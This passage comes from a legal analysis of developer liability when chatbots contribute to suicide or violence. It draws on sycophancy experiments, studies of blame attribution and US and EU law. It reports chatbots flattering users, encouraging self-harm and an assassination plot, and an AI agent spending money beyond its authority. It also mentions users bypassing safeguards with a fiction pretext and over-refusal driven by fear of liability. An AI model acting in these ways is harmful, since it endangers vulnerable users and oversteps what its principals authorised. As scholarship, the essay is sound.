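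The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI, over eight rounds of messages. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effect hardly varied with personality, age or attitudes toward AI.

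That last finding weakens the argument that only unusual people respond to a chatbot's flattery. Still, becoming surer that one was right in a quarrel is far from believing that one's mother is an assassin. The experiment shows that agreement can strengthen a belief the user already held, but not how far it can do so.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, criticized the human comparison in this line of research because most of it came from Reddit, where people expect argument. For a fairer comparison, they had participants decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to an AI, another participant or nobody. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisers. The AI was still more sycophantic, affirming what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations,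 compared with 47% for human advisers.

Yet the conversations had no clear effect on what people gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a 21-pence increase, but their AI was instructed to raise donations, while this one was instructed only to advise. A chatbot in ordinary use is more like an adviser, so the company can argue that sycophantic advice need not alter a decision. However, agreeing with someone's plan would not be expected to change it. The danger in a suicide case is that the person carries out a plan he might have abandoned, and participants deciding how to split a prize have little reason to abandon their plans.

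When the researchers asked the AI directly how it would divide the money, it gave everything to charity every time. In conversation, when it named a figure, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers, because it adapted to the person it was talking to. A harmful reply may thus depend on both the AI's design and the user's earlier messages, and jurors reading the chat logs will find it hard to separate the two. Participants who thought their adviser more sycophantic also tended to think it less manipulative. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that users may not recognize agreement as a form of influence. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, influence is manipulative when the person being influenced doesn't recognize it.

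People report acting on chatbots' advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal matter such as health, work or a relationship, 75% later reported following its advice, though many may have already intended to do what it advised. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than an AI, but the AI was equally persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), however, people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This supports treating most users as capable of judging what they read, but it leaves open whether someone in a severe depression would judge a bad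 justification equally well.

There is less evidence about emotional reliance, which is central to Sewell Setzer's case. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes research at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots created the strongest attachment. Wanting something more while liking it less resembles addiction, so this research supports the claim that a chatbot's design can make it hard to stop using, but it does not connect that attachment to suicide.

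### What a developer could have foreseen

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

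A company that has published those numbers can hardly argue that it did not expect suicidal people to use its product. A developer that counts distressed users every week differs from the companies in *Meow Media*, which had never heard of the killer. The figures and the research on sycophancy together make it foreseeable that a chatbot will sometimes agree with a person who is in danger.

These figures do not make a particular death foreseeable, since most of those 1.2 million people will not die by suicide. They also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot and some may turn to one for help. These limits matter less for a claim about the product's design than for a claim that the company should have intervened with one user.

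The timing of these findings also limits what they can prove. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and OpenAI published its estimate that October, the same month Cheng and colleagues first released their results. Later research can help prove that a design had a certain effect, but not that the developer knew about the effect earlier.

### Why an average cannot explain one death

Even a perfect experiment would measure an average effect. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100,000 people to a sycophantic chatbot and another 100,000 to a safer one, then follow both groups for a year. Twelve people in the sycophantic group die by suicide, and ten in the safer group. Leaving chance aside, the sycophantic design adds two deaths.

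If the sycophantic design never prevented a death, it caused two of the twelve deaths, or one sixth. But some lonely people may have stayed alive because they found it comforting. Let *a* be the number of people who would die only with the sycophantic chatbot, *b* the number who would die only with the safer one, and *c* the number who would die with either. In the experiment, *a* + *c* = 12 and *b* + *c* = 10, so *a* − *b* = 2, but *a* could be anything from 2 to 12. The probability that the sycophantic design caused a particular one of the twelve deaths could therefore be anywhere from one sixth to one.

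The upper end of that range is implausible, since it requires the design to have saved exactly as many people as would otherwise have died. But even equal death rates would not disprove causation in a particular case, because a product that saves ten people and kills ten others leaves the death rate unchanged.

No one is likely to run such an experiment. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they thought might encourage them. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress, and similar caution keeps most experiments away from the people most at risk. The experiment would also need a very large sample. If 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, close to the American rate, and a defect raised that rate by half, researchers would need roughly 560,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual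 statistical standard.

Less direct studies are possible. Researchers could give distressed people either an ordinary chatbot or one with extra safeguards and measure suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than deaths by suicide. They could also test how a model replies to simulated users in crisis, without putting anyone at risk. These tests can show whether a chatbot encourages or discourages self-harm. Encouragement would be evidence of a defect, but researchers would still have to infer the effect on a real person.

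### How people divide cause and blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews psychological research, begun well before chatbots, on how people judge cause and blame. People generally give more weight to events close to the outcome than to earlier ones, and more to deliberate human acts than to natural events. *Judgments of Cause and Blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008) found that people rate an act in a causal chain as more causal and more blameworthy when the person intended the outcome or could have foreseen it. These results broadly confirm Hart and Honoré's description of common sense, except that people treat causation as a matter of degree. They attribute much of the outcome to a deliberate act but still attribute some of it to the other people involved.

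*Manipulating Morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) described people who did something wrong in a situation that somebody else had created. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the other person had intended him to do it, because they saw him as less of a cause. This reduction depended on his doing exactly what that person intended. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) also found that people hold a manipulated person less responsible, most of all when the manipulation bypassed the person's own mental states.

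Both findings could help a chatbot company, because nobody there is likely to have intended the death, and a chatbot that talks a user into something works through the user's thoughts instead of bypassing them. The findings would be more likely to help a family if jurors thought the chatbot itself wanted something from the user, as Sewell may have thought when the Daenerys character asked him to come home.

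### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado tested judgments about AI with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about a hacking incident that caused millions of dollars in losses at the fictional Zonda National Bank. They rated how much each party caused the incident, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. Each rating used a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the scores for one story did not have to add up to 100.

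In the basic version, a user named Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack the bank. The first 50 people to read it rated the AI 80 for causality and Brown 42. The researchers then changed who chose the goal, who chose the means and who carried out the hacking, and in some versions added the AI's developer. The table gives the average causality ratings from these later experiments.

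| What happens in the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | |
| The AI tells the user to hack the bank, and he does | 84 | 56 | |
| The AI tells the user to make money, and he decides to hack | 93 | 27 | |
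| The user tells the AI to hack; the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack; the developer had not tested properly | 38 | 73 | 82 |

The version in which the AI tells the user to hack the bank is the closest to the chatbot lawsuits. Participants considered the user, who chose to obey, the main cause, but they still gave the AI 56 for causality and 57 for blame. When the AI only told him to make money, its causality rating fell to 27. Ordinary people therefore seem to care a great deal about whether the AI proposed the harmful act or only said something that led to it. An ambiguous phrase such as "come home" would be hard to classify.

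In the versions with a developer, participants rated the developer as highly blameworthy even though it was furthest from the hacking. They blamed a developer that had failed to test properly (82) about as much as one that had found the danger and released the AI anyway (78), although they thought the second was better able to foresee the harm. Negligence law similarly does not excuse a company merely because it avoided finding out about a danger.

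The researchers report that the developer's presence made the user seem less of a cause. In the story where the AI decides to hack, the user's rating fell from 51 to 38, while the AI's fell from 80 to 73, which was not a significant change. The finding deserves some caution because the user's two ratings came from separate experiments, the difference between them was only just significant (*p* = .040), and the researchers found no significant difference between his drop and the AI's. The story with the developer also differed in that Brown went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. That should have made him look worse, so it probably does not explain the drop in his rating.

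The effect also disappeared when the user had meant to do harm. His rating was 82 without the developer and 86 with it. The pattern was the same in a final experiment, where describing the AI as a language model working with a separate tool cut the innocent user's rating from 51 to 25 but did not significantly change the malicious user's. Kominsky and colleagues (2015) had found in *Causal Superseding* that one person's contribution seems less causal when somebody else's breaks a norm. The bank experiments suggest that this effect is much weaker when the first person also did something wrong.

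### What this suggests about juries

The results predict that jurors in a family's lawsuit over a killing will hold the killer mainly responsible, whatever they learn about the developer, but will not necessarily excuse the developer for that reason. Jurors' response to a suicide is harder to predict. They may see the person who died as a victim who broke no norm, in which case evidence of the company's carelessness could considerably reduce that person's share of the blame. Or they may see the suicide as a deliberate act, or morally disapprove of it, and treat the person more like the malicious user.

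None of the experiments combined the features that matter most: an AI that encourages a person, a person who then acts, and a developer that was careless about the danger. None involved a death, a child or mental illness. Participants also read a short, undisputed account and answered alone, whereas jurors hear conflicting evidence, receive instructions and have to persuade one another. The setting also seems to matter. Carro and Lagnado mention work by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) in which people assigned fairly similar causality and blame to AI and human agents in mental health care.

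The ratings also depart from the legal tests. In the story with a malicious user and a developer, participants put the chance of the losses happening without the user at 59 out of 100, and without the AI at 24. By these estimates, the losses would probably have happened without the user, and the AI made more difference than he did under the but-for test. Yet participants rated the user as much more of a cause, at 86 compared with 54 for the AI. They appear to have let his bad intentions affect a question that the law treats as factual. In a chatbot case, the same tendency could lead jurors who are angry at a company to find cause in fact on weak evidence, or those who blame the user to overlook good evidence against the company.

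Comparative fault creates another difficulty because software cannot legally be at fault. In the same story, the blame ratings were 88 for the user, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI. If jurors leave out the AI's blame and divide the rest in proportion, the developer bears about 47% of the fault. If they assign the AI's blame to the developer, its share rises to about 59%. A lawyer who persuades jurors to treat the chatbot's conduct as the company's could therefore change the damages substantially, even though the user's conduct is the same.

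## Where a developer's duty of care ends

Jurors can divide fault between a user and a developer only if a judge lets the case reach them. Scholars disagree about which cases should reach a jury, and about whether the limit on liability should come from the user's choice, what the developer could foresee, or the duty of care itself.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley studied the problem in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), more than a year before Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. In one of the few incidents they had to work from, a Belgian man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot about climate change for six weeks. His widow said it had encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the planet. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley expected such families to face serious legal obstacles. Aiding and abetting requires more than carelessness, defendants in suicide cases can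 blame the victim's mental instability, and courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. They still opposed general immunity for AI companies, but also warned against broad liability.

### The user's choice as the limit

Legal academics Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers think the families' claims should usually fail. In Techdirt's *Human Problems*, they accept that a harm might not have occurred without a chatbot, but argue that the connection is typically too weak for proximate cause. Public health experts trace suicide to a mixture of influences such as childhood trauma, isolation and discrimination. A chatbot is a general-purpose tool whose replies depend on what the user types. In Sewell Setzer's case, they point to his anxiety, poor sleep and withdrawal from teachers and friends. They add that, according to his mother's complaint, the app had cut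 off earlier conversations about suicide.

They also compare blaming chatbots for suicide to earlier claims that comic books and rock music caused juvenile delinquency and that video games caused violence. That history is a reason to doubt that chatbots explain a national trend in suicide, but it does not help a jury decide whether a chatbot contributed to one boy's death. Much of the remaining argument concerns cause in fact, and the substantial-factor test does not require the chatbot to be the only cause. The connection can also be close in time, as when Sewell died moments after the chatbot urged him to come home.

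The argument is more persuasive when it rests on respect for the person who made the decision. If a lucid adult decides to end his life after months of thought, a court that attributes his death to the last thing he read treats him as unable to decide for himself. But most of the lawsuits describe children, or adults with delusions or severe depression, whose acts Hart and Honoré did not count as fully voluntary.

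### Liability for every foreseeable choice

At the other extreme, a developer would remain liable for any choice it could have foreseen. Such a rule seems to protect chatbot developers, because nobody can know in advance which harmful sentence a model will produce. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the legal scholar Anat Lior's reply that courts should assess foreseeability more generally. Developers know that models sometimes fail in dangerous ways, so they can foresee that kind of failure without foreseeing the particular sentence.

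Yao accepts this as a reason to recognize a duty, but objects that it does not help a court divide fault between a developer and a user. It also applies too broadly, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee almost any kind of tragedy among them, whether or not its product contributes to any. The scope-of-risk test avoids this problem because the developer must first have been careless. A developer that took every reasonable precaution is not liable merely because it could have predicted that some of its users would kill themselves. Most of the dispute is then about which precautions are reasonable.

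### Manipulation and known vulnerability

An intermediate answer would keep the developer liable only if its chatbot manipulated the user, or if the developer knew that the user was vulnerable. Much of the argument for this comes from Krook, who writes mainly about European regulation. People trust a chatbot more when it has a name, a face and a sociable manner. The user may want comfort from the relationship while the company wants profit. Krook thinks companies can foresee the danger, since Meta spent "thousands of hours" on adversarial testing before it released a set of celebrity chatbots in 2023.

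*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a man with a mental illness who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that his purpose was to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Police arrested him on the grounds of a royal residence. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook argues that a person who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because even a brief expression of approval can be enough in English law. But software cannot have a guilty mind, and the judge did not focus on the responsibility of the company behind Replika.

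American civil law has a comparable rule. Under section 876 of the Restatement (Second), as Yao explains, a person can be liable for knowingly giving substantial encouragement to someone else's breach of duty. The rule applies more easily to a killing than to a suicide, because a person who dies by suicide has not usually breached a duty to anyone else. A family would also have to prove that someone at the company knew what the user was doing.

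The main difficulty with the intermediate answer is also deciding what the developer must have known. Henderson and colleagues asked whether it must have known only that its chatbot might contribute to someone's death, or that the chatbot was pushing a particular person toward self-harm. Every large developer has the general knowledge, so requiring only that would be hardly narrower than liability for all foreseeable choices. Requiring actual knowledge about the individual would give companies a reason to monitor less. Courts could avoid both results by also counting what the company should have learned about the user, such as his plain statement that he intends to die.

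### Duty as the limit

A judge who holds that the developer owed no duty does not have to decide how free the user's choice was. Henderson and colleagues mention a mushroom encyclopedia that wrongly presented a deadly species as edible. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. A reader who trusts such a book has not made an informed choice, so the voluntary intervention principle would not have protected the publisher. Law professor Jane Bambauer explains such cases through either duty or proximate cause, because nobody has a general duty to publish accurate information for strangers.

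A chatbot writes its answer for the person who asked, which weakens any comparison a developer might draw to an encyclopedia. Courts have sometimes held people liable for careless statements that led to physical injury. In a 1997 California case, an administrator's former school employers had written him falsely positive recommendations, and a student sued them after he sexually assaulted her. The court let her claim for negligent misrepresentation proceed, even though his crime came between their letters and her injury.

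Drawing the line by duty has a cost. If developers owe no duty, the law protects a reckless company as fully as a careful one. If they do owe a duty, someone still has to decide what it requires. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would have to build in

- confirmation from the user before any high-risk action
- information about sources and uncertainty when a user might rely on the system's advice
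- regular checks that the system is still pursuing the user's goals, especially on sensitive subjects
- tamper-evident records of what the user and the system did.

The standard draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together. In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. The user had chosen the goal but not the means, so Yao would consider holding the developer liable if the developer had set no spending limit or approval step. The user would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent authority to make payments.

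Yao also considers a companion chatbot, modeled partly on Garcia's allegations, that gradually starts encouraging self-harm although the user never asked it to. Yao compares the chatbot to an employee who abandons his work to pursue his own business. An employer is not liable for what such an employee does, and by analogy the user is not liable for what the chatbot wrote. The developer is strictly liable, because it built a system that could change course without checking with the user.

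This explains who is responsible for the chatbot's words, but in a suicide case the defense relies on what the user did after reading them. Yao calls the design the proximate cause of the chatbot's drift, which does not make it the proximate cause of a death. The example also assumes that the chatbot changed the direction of the conversation, whereas many families allege nearly the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot followed the user too readily. Checking that the chatbot is still pursuing the user's goals will not protect a user who has said he wants help to die. The developer would also have to check whether the conversation endangers him.

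Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, focus on how to prove fault. They worry that an AI system's independence hides the human decisions behind it, and propose using the system's observable features as evidence about those decisions. The goals it pursues would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. A causal graph would then help a court apportion blame among developers, companies that adapt or deploy a model, and users.

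A family could use this approach if engineers had trained a model to prolong conversations and the model could also detect suicidal messages. Together, those facts would suggest that the company had a reason to interrupt some conversations but had designed its product to continue them. However, jurors should not infer that the developer intended anyone's death from the fact that it trained the model to prolong conversations.

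### One case, four ways

The legal tests are easier to compare on a single set of facts. Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot, and a user dies by suicide after talking to it. Assume that the family can prove cause in fact, and that the suicide rule applies strictly, with exceptions only for custody, deliberate cruelty and insanity that the defendant caused.

| What the chatbot does | Suicide rule | Scope-of-risk test | Voluntary intervention principle |
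|---|---|---|---|
| Gives neutral information to an adult who shows no distress | Claim fails | Claim fails | Claim fails |
| Encourages a lucid adult to die | Claim fails | Claim can succeed | Uncertain |
| Encourages a 15-year-old whose distress is in the logs | Claim fails | Claim can succeed | Claim can succeed |
| Gives information to a lucid adult who has defeated its safeguards | Claim fails | Depends on the safeguards | Claim usually fails |

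The first case involves neutral information. Owen, who is 35, asks a chatbot a factual question, and it gives an answer he could have found in an ordinary reference book. Nothing he has written suggests that he is in danger. The company is not liable under any of the tests, but the reasons differ. Under the suicide rule, Owen's suicide is enough to defeat the claim. Under the scope-of-risk test, his family loses because answering the question was not careless. Under the voluntary intervention principle, the company is not liable because Owen freely used an opportunity that it had no particular duty to deny him.

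The reasons would matter if Owen had written an hour earlier that he wanted to die. The suicide rule would give the same result, but the answer could now be careless because of the risk that he would kill himself. A judge who followed Hart and Honoré would have to decide whether the company should have guarded against Owen's choice, as the decorator in *Stansbie v Troman* should have guarded against thieves. That decision would depend more on the company's duty than on whether Owen chose freely.

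Now suppose Owen, who is unhappy but thinking clearly, tells the chatbot that he is considering suicide, and it praises his courage and urges him not to wait. The suicide rule still defeats the claim unless the family can show that the company meant to hurt him. The scope-of-risk test does not defeat it, because the risk in encouraging a suicidal person is that he will act on it.

The voluntary intervention principle is harder to apply here. Owen's decision was free, but the chatbot gave him a reason for it, and Honoré accepted that the law could hold an adviser responsible even without calling the advice a cause. A jury could instead account for Owen's freedom by assigning him much of the fault, reducing the damages.

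The tests differ most when the user is a child in visible distress. Lena, who is 15, has told the chatbot for three weeks that she hates herself and wants to die, and the company's software has flagged a dozen of her messages. The chatbot writes that nobody else understands her and that death would bring her peace. Her age and state of mind make her act less than fully voluntary, and her suicide is exactly the risk that made the chatbot's replies dangerous. Yet the strict suicide rule protects the company just as it did when the chatbot answered Owen's factual question, and treating the two cases alike is very hard to justify. A court could instead follow *Scott v. Amazon* and decline to apply that rule to a defendant that knew of the risk.

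In the last version, the chatbot refuses Owen's request for dangerous information, and he sets out to bypass its safeguards. If he is thinking clearly, he has deliberately exploited the situation, so the voluntary intervention principle normally protects the company. Yao would also assign a user more of the fault for deciding to bypass a safeguard.

Under the scope-of-risk test, the answer depends on how hard the safeguards were to defeat. If Owen only had to say that he was writing a novel, and the company's own tests had shown that this worked, a jury could find that the company had left a known weakness in place. The hospital in *Hunt* was responsible for an unlocked door even though its patient was looking for a way out. If Owen needed days of work and specialized software, the company probably took reasonable care, in which case the claim fails before the court considers proximate cause.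 Lena, a determined 15-year-old, might be skillful enough to defeat the safeguards but too immature for her choice to relieve the company of responsibility.

Henderson and colleagues discuss a related case in which a man defeats a model's safeguards and uses it to bully vulnerable strangers. They think his conduct might be a superseding cause, and that the case for holding him liable gets stronger the more he modifies the system. But they accept that the company might still face a negligence claim if reasonable precautions could have stopped him.

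### Hidden purposes and other companies' models

A developer can respond only to what it is able to notice, so it should not be liable for answering a question that came with no warning signs. If courts judged an answer by what the user later did with it, developers would have to refuse any question that a dangerous person might ask, even when it came from a nurse, a novelist or a worried parent. Negligence law does not require this. The position changes if the user's earlier messages reveal his purpose, or if the chatbot has taught him how to disguise it, as Mother Jones reported about the Tumbler Ridge case.

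Krook would also create criminal offenses for users who knowingly bypass a system's safeguards. Such offenses might deter someone planning a fraud or an attack, but they would make little sense for a suicidal user. The threat of prosecution could discourage him from telling anyone what he had done.

The company that trains a model is often not the one that offers it to the public. Suppose one firm licenses a model to another, which builds a companion app, instructs the characters to act hurt whenever a user tries to leave, and turns off the crisis warnings. The second firm made the most important choices, and only it can see the conversations. The model's maker would have a good argument that its duty ended when it supplied a tested model and clear instructions, but that argument would be weaker if the maker knew what the app did and adapted its technology to suit the app, much as Garcia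 alleged Google did.

Under a rule from drug cases, which Yao discusses in connection with professional users, a drugmaker can satisfy its duty to warn a patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. Courts might similarly let a model maker satisfy its duty by warning a competent business customer about known dangers. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor examines each patient and has a professional duty to act in that patient's interest, while an app company may profit from ignoring the warning.

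A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model, gives up even more control. It cannot withdraw people's copies or see how they use them. This is a reason not to impose a duty to monitor use, but it also makes careful testing before release more important.

### Monitoring, privacy and fear of liability

A duty to notice danger requires a company to examine what people write. Yao's records would help families and courts find out what happened, but they would also preserve users' most private conversations, which hackers, employers or a hostile spouse might later obtain. Automated checks that leave no lasting record intrude less but provide less evidence after a death.

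Telling somebody else about a conversation intrudes on the user more than interrupting it does. A parent who learns that a child is suicidal may save the child's life, but some children are in distress because of how their parents treat them. Alerting others could also discourage users from being honest, as the judges in *Nally* feared would happen in church counseling. A company can reduce that harm by explaining its policy in advance and limiting alerts to serious danger.

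Fear of liability could also make chatbots less useful to people in distress. The Techdirt essay suggests that chatbots could help identify teenagers at risk and create opportunities to intervene. Suppose that among a large group of suicidal users, conversations with a chatbot save three people and lead to the death of one who would otherwise have lived. The company can expect a lawsuit over the death, but nobody brings a case about the three survivors. If the company responds by ending every conversation that mentions suicide, it avoids the lawsuit, but two more people die overall.

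The law gives companies a reason to make their chatbots refuse to talk about suicide. A company whose chatbot refuses can argue that it merely failed to help, while one whose chatbot tries to help risks liability for doing it badly. Negligence law weakens this incentive if a family that sues must identify a reasonable alternative, because the chatbot is then compared with one that offers support without encouraging suicide. Legislatures could also protect companies that follow an approved crisis procedure, as they protect volunteers who give first aid, but that protection should not cover a company whose chatbot urges someone to die.

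Legal rules can also discourage safer design in less obvious ways. Henderson and colleagues found that a model was more likely to qualify for immunity under Section 230 if it only quoted other people's text. Yet one such system answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things *not* to do. They also noted that a company can make a model safer by paying people to write and rate its training examples, but this makes the company look more like the author of the model's output. If a court treated that work as evidence against the company, it would penalize the company for making its model safer.

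### California's new statutes

California has passed three laws that bear directly on these disputes. The narrowest is AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this law, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person.

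In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell connected the bill she wrote to cases in which, she said, AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". But the law removes only one possible intervening cause, the AI system itself. OpenAI can still argue that Adam Raine's own decision was a superseding cause, that his death was unforeseeable or that other people were at fault, and it has raised defenses close to these.

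The California Legislature's analysis *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) acknowledged that no court had yet tested the autonomy defense. It illustrated the bill with a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software, which then accelerates a car toward a closed road and injures a pedestrian. No human choice comes between the software's error and the injury, so blocking the autonomy defense removes much of what the company could argue. In a suicide case, the company could still point to the user's own choice.

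TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text expressly preserves those arguments, which answers most of that objection. A company may not argue that its chatbot acted on its own, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the chatbot would write. Because the same evidence can support both arguments, judges will have the difficult task of deciding when a company is making the forbidden argument in different words.

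The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying anyone.

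A person who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Because of the words "as a result of", a family must still prove causation as well as a violation. One harmful reply may not be a violation, because the law requires an operator to maintain a protocol but does not require that the protocol always work. Following the statute does not excuse a company from its other duties, so Lena's family could sue for negligence even if the company had referred her to a crisis line every day.

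Under the statute, an operator has extra duties to minors only if it knows their age, which could give companies a reason not to find out. The law's coverage is also unclear. It defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain uncertain whether the law covers general-purpose systems. A model maker that does not offer the platform to users is not an "operator" under the statute, whereas AB 316 applies to anyone who developed the AI.

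In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which supporters named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to adopt safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the user's parents and could face liability for failing to act. OpenAI supported the measure.

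The alert requirement could matter more to families than either earlier law. They would not have to argue that a chatbot company resembles a therapist, because the legislature has already imposed the duty. Under the reasoning in *Hunt*, the child's own choice would be a weak defense. The family would still have to prove cause in fact and show that the chatbot detected the danger.

### Congress and the European Union

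A 2023 Senate bill that Henderson and colleagues mention would have made clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI, but it lapsed. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a broader proposal, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. As introduced, it would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims against developers in federal court. That would largely settle whether a chatbot is a product, but not whether a particular defect caused a particular death. The bill will also lapse if it has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

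The European Union has already decided that software counts as a product. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Member states had to adopt it into national law by December 9, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive's introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts will still have to decide when harmful advice is a defect in the software.

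The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A court must presume a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". It must also presume a link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a link is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. These rules could help a family that cannot find out how a model works. They help less with establishing what the user would have done after a different conversation, which is the hardest question in a suicide case.

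A company that supplies a defective model as a component can be liable alongside the company that built the final product. The supplier escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the final product's design or from the other company's instructions. In the companion app example, that defense would protect the model maker if the app company had caused the problem by turning off the warnings.

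Article 13 treats violence and suicide differently. If a defect and a third party's act both cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Suppose a defective chatbot encourages Owen to kill a neighbor, and the neighbor's family loses €1 million. Even if Owen is 80% to blame, the developer owes the family the full amount and must try to recover a share from Owen. But the rule applies only when the defect is a cause of the damage, so a developer could still argue that, under national law, Owen's crime prevented the defect from being a legal cause of the death. A court that accepted this argument would bring back the old doctrine of intervening acts.

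If Owen kills himself, he is the injured person, and a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of his own fault. The directive leaves open whether a suicide counts as fault and how much it should matter. A court could refuse compensation for a lucid adult who defeated every safeguard, award part of it for one the chatbot encouraged, and award all of it for Lena.
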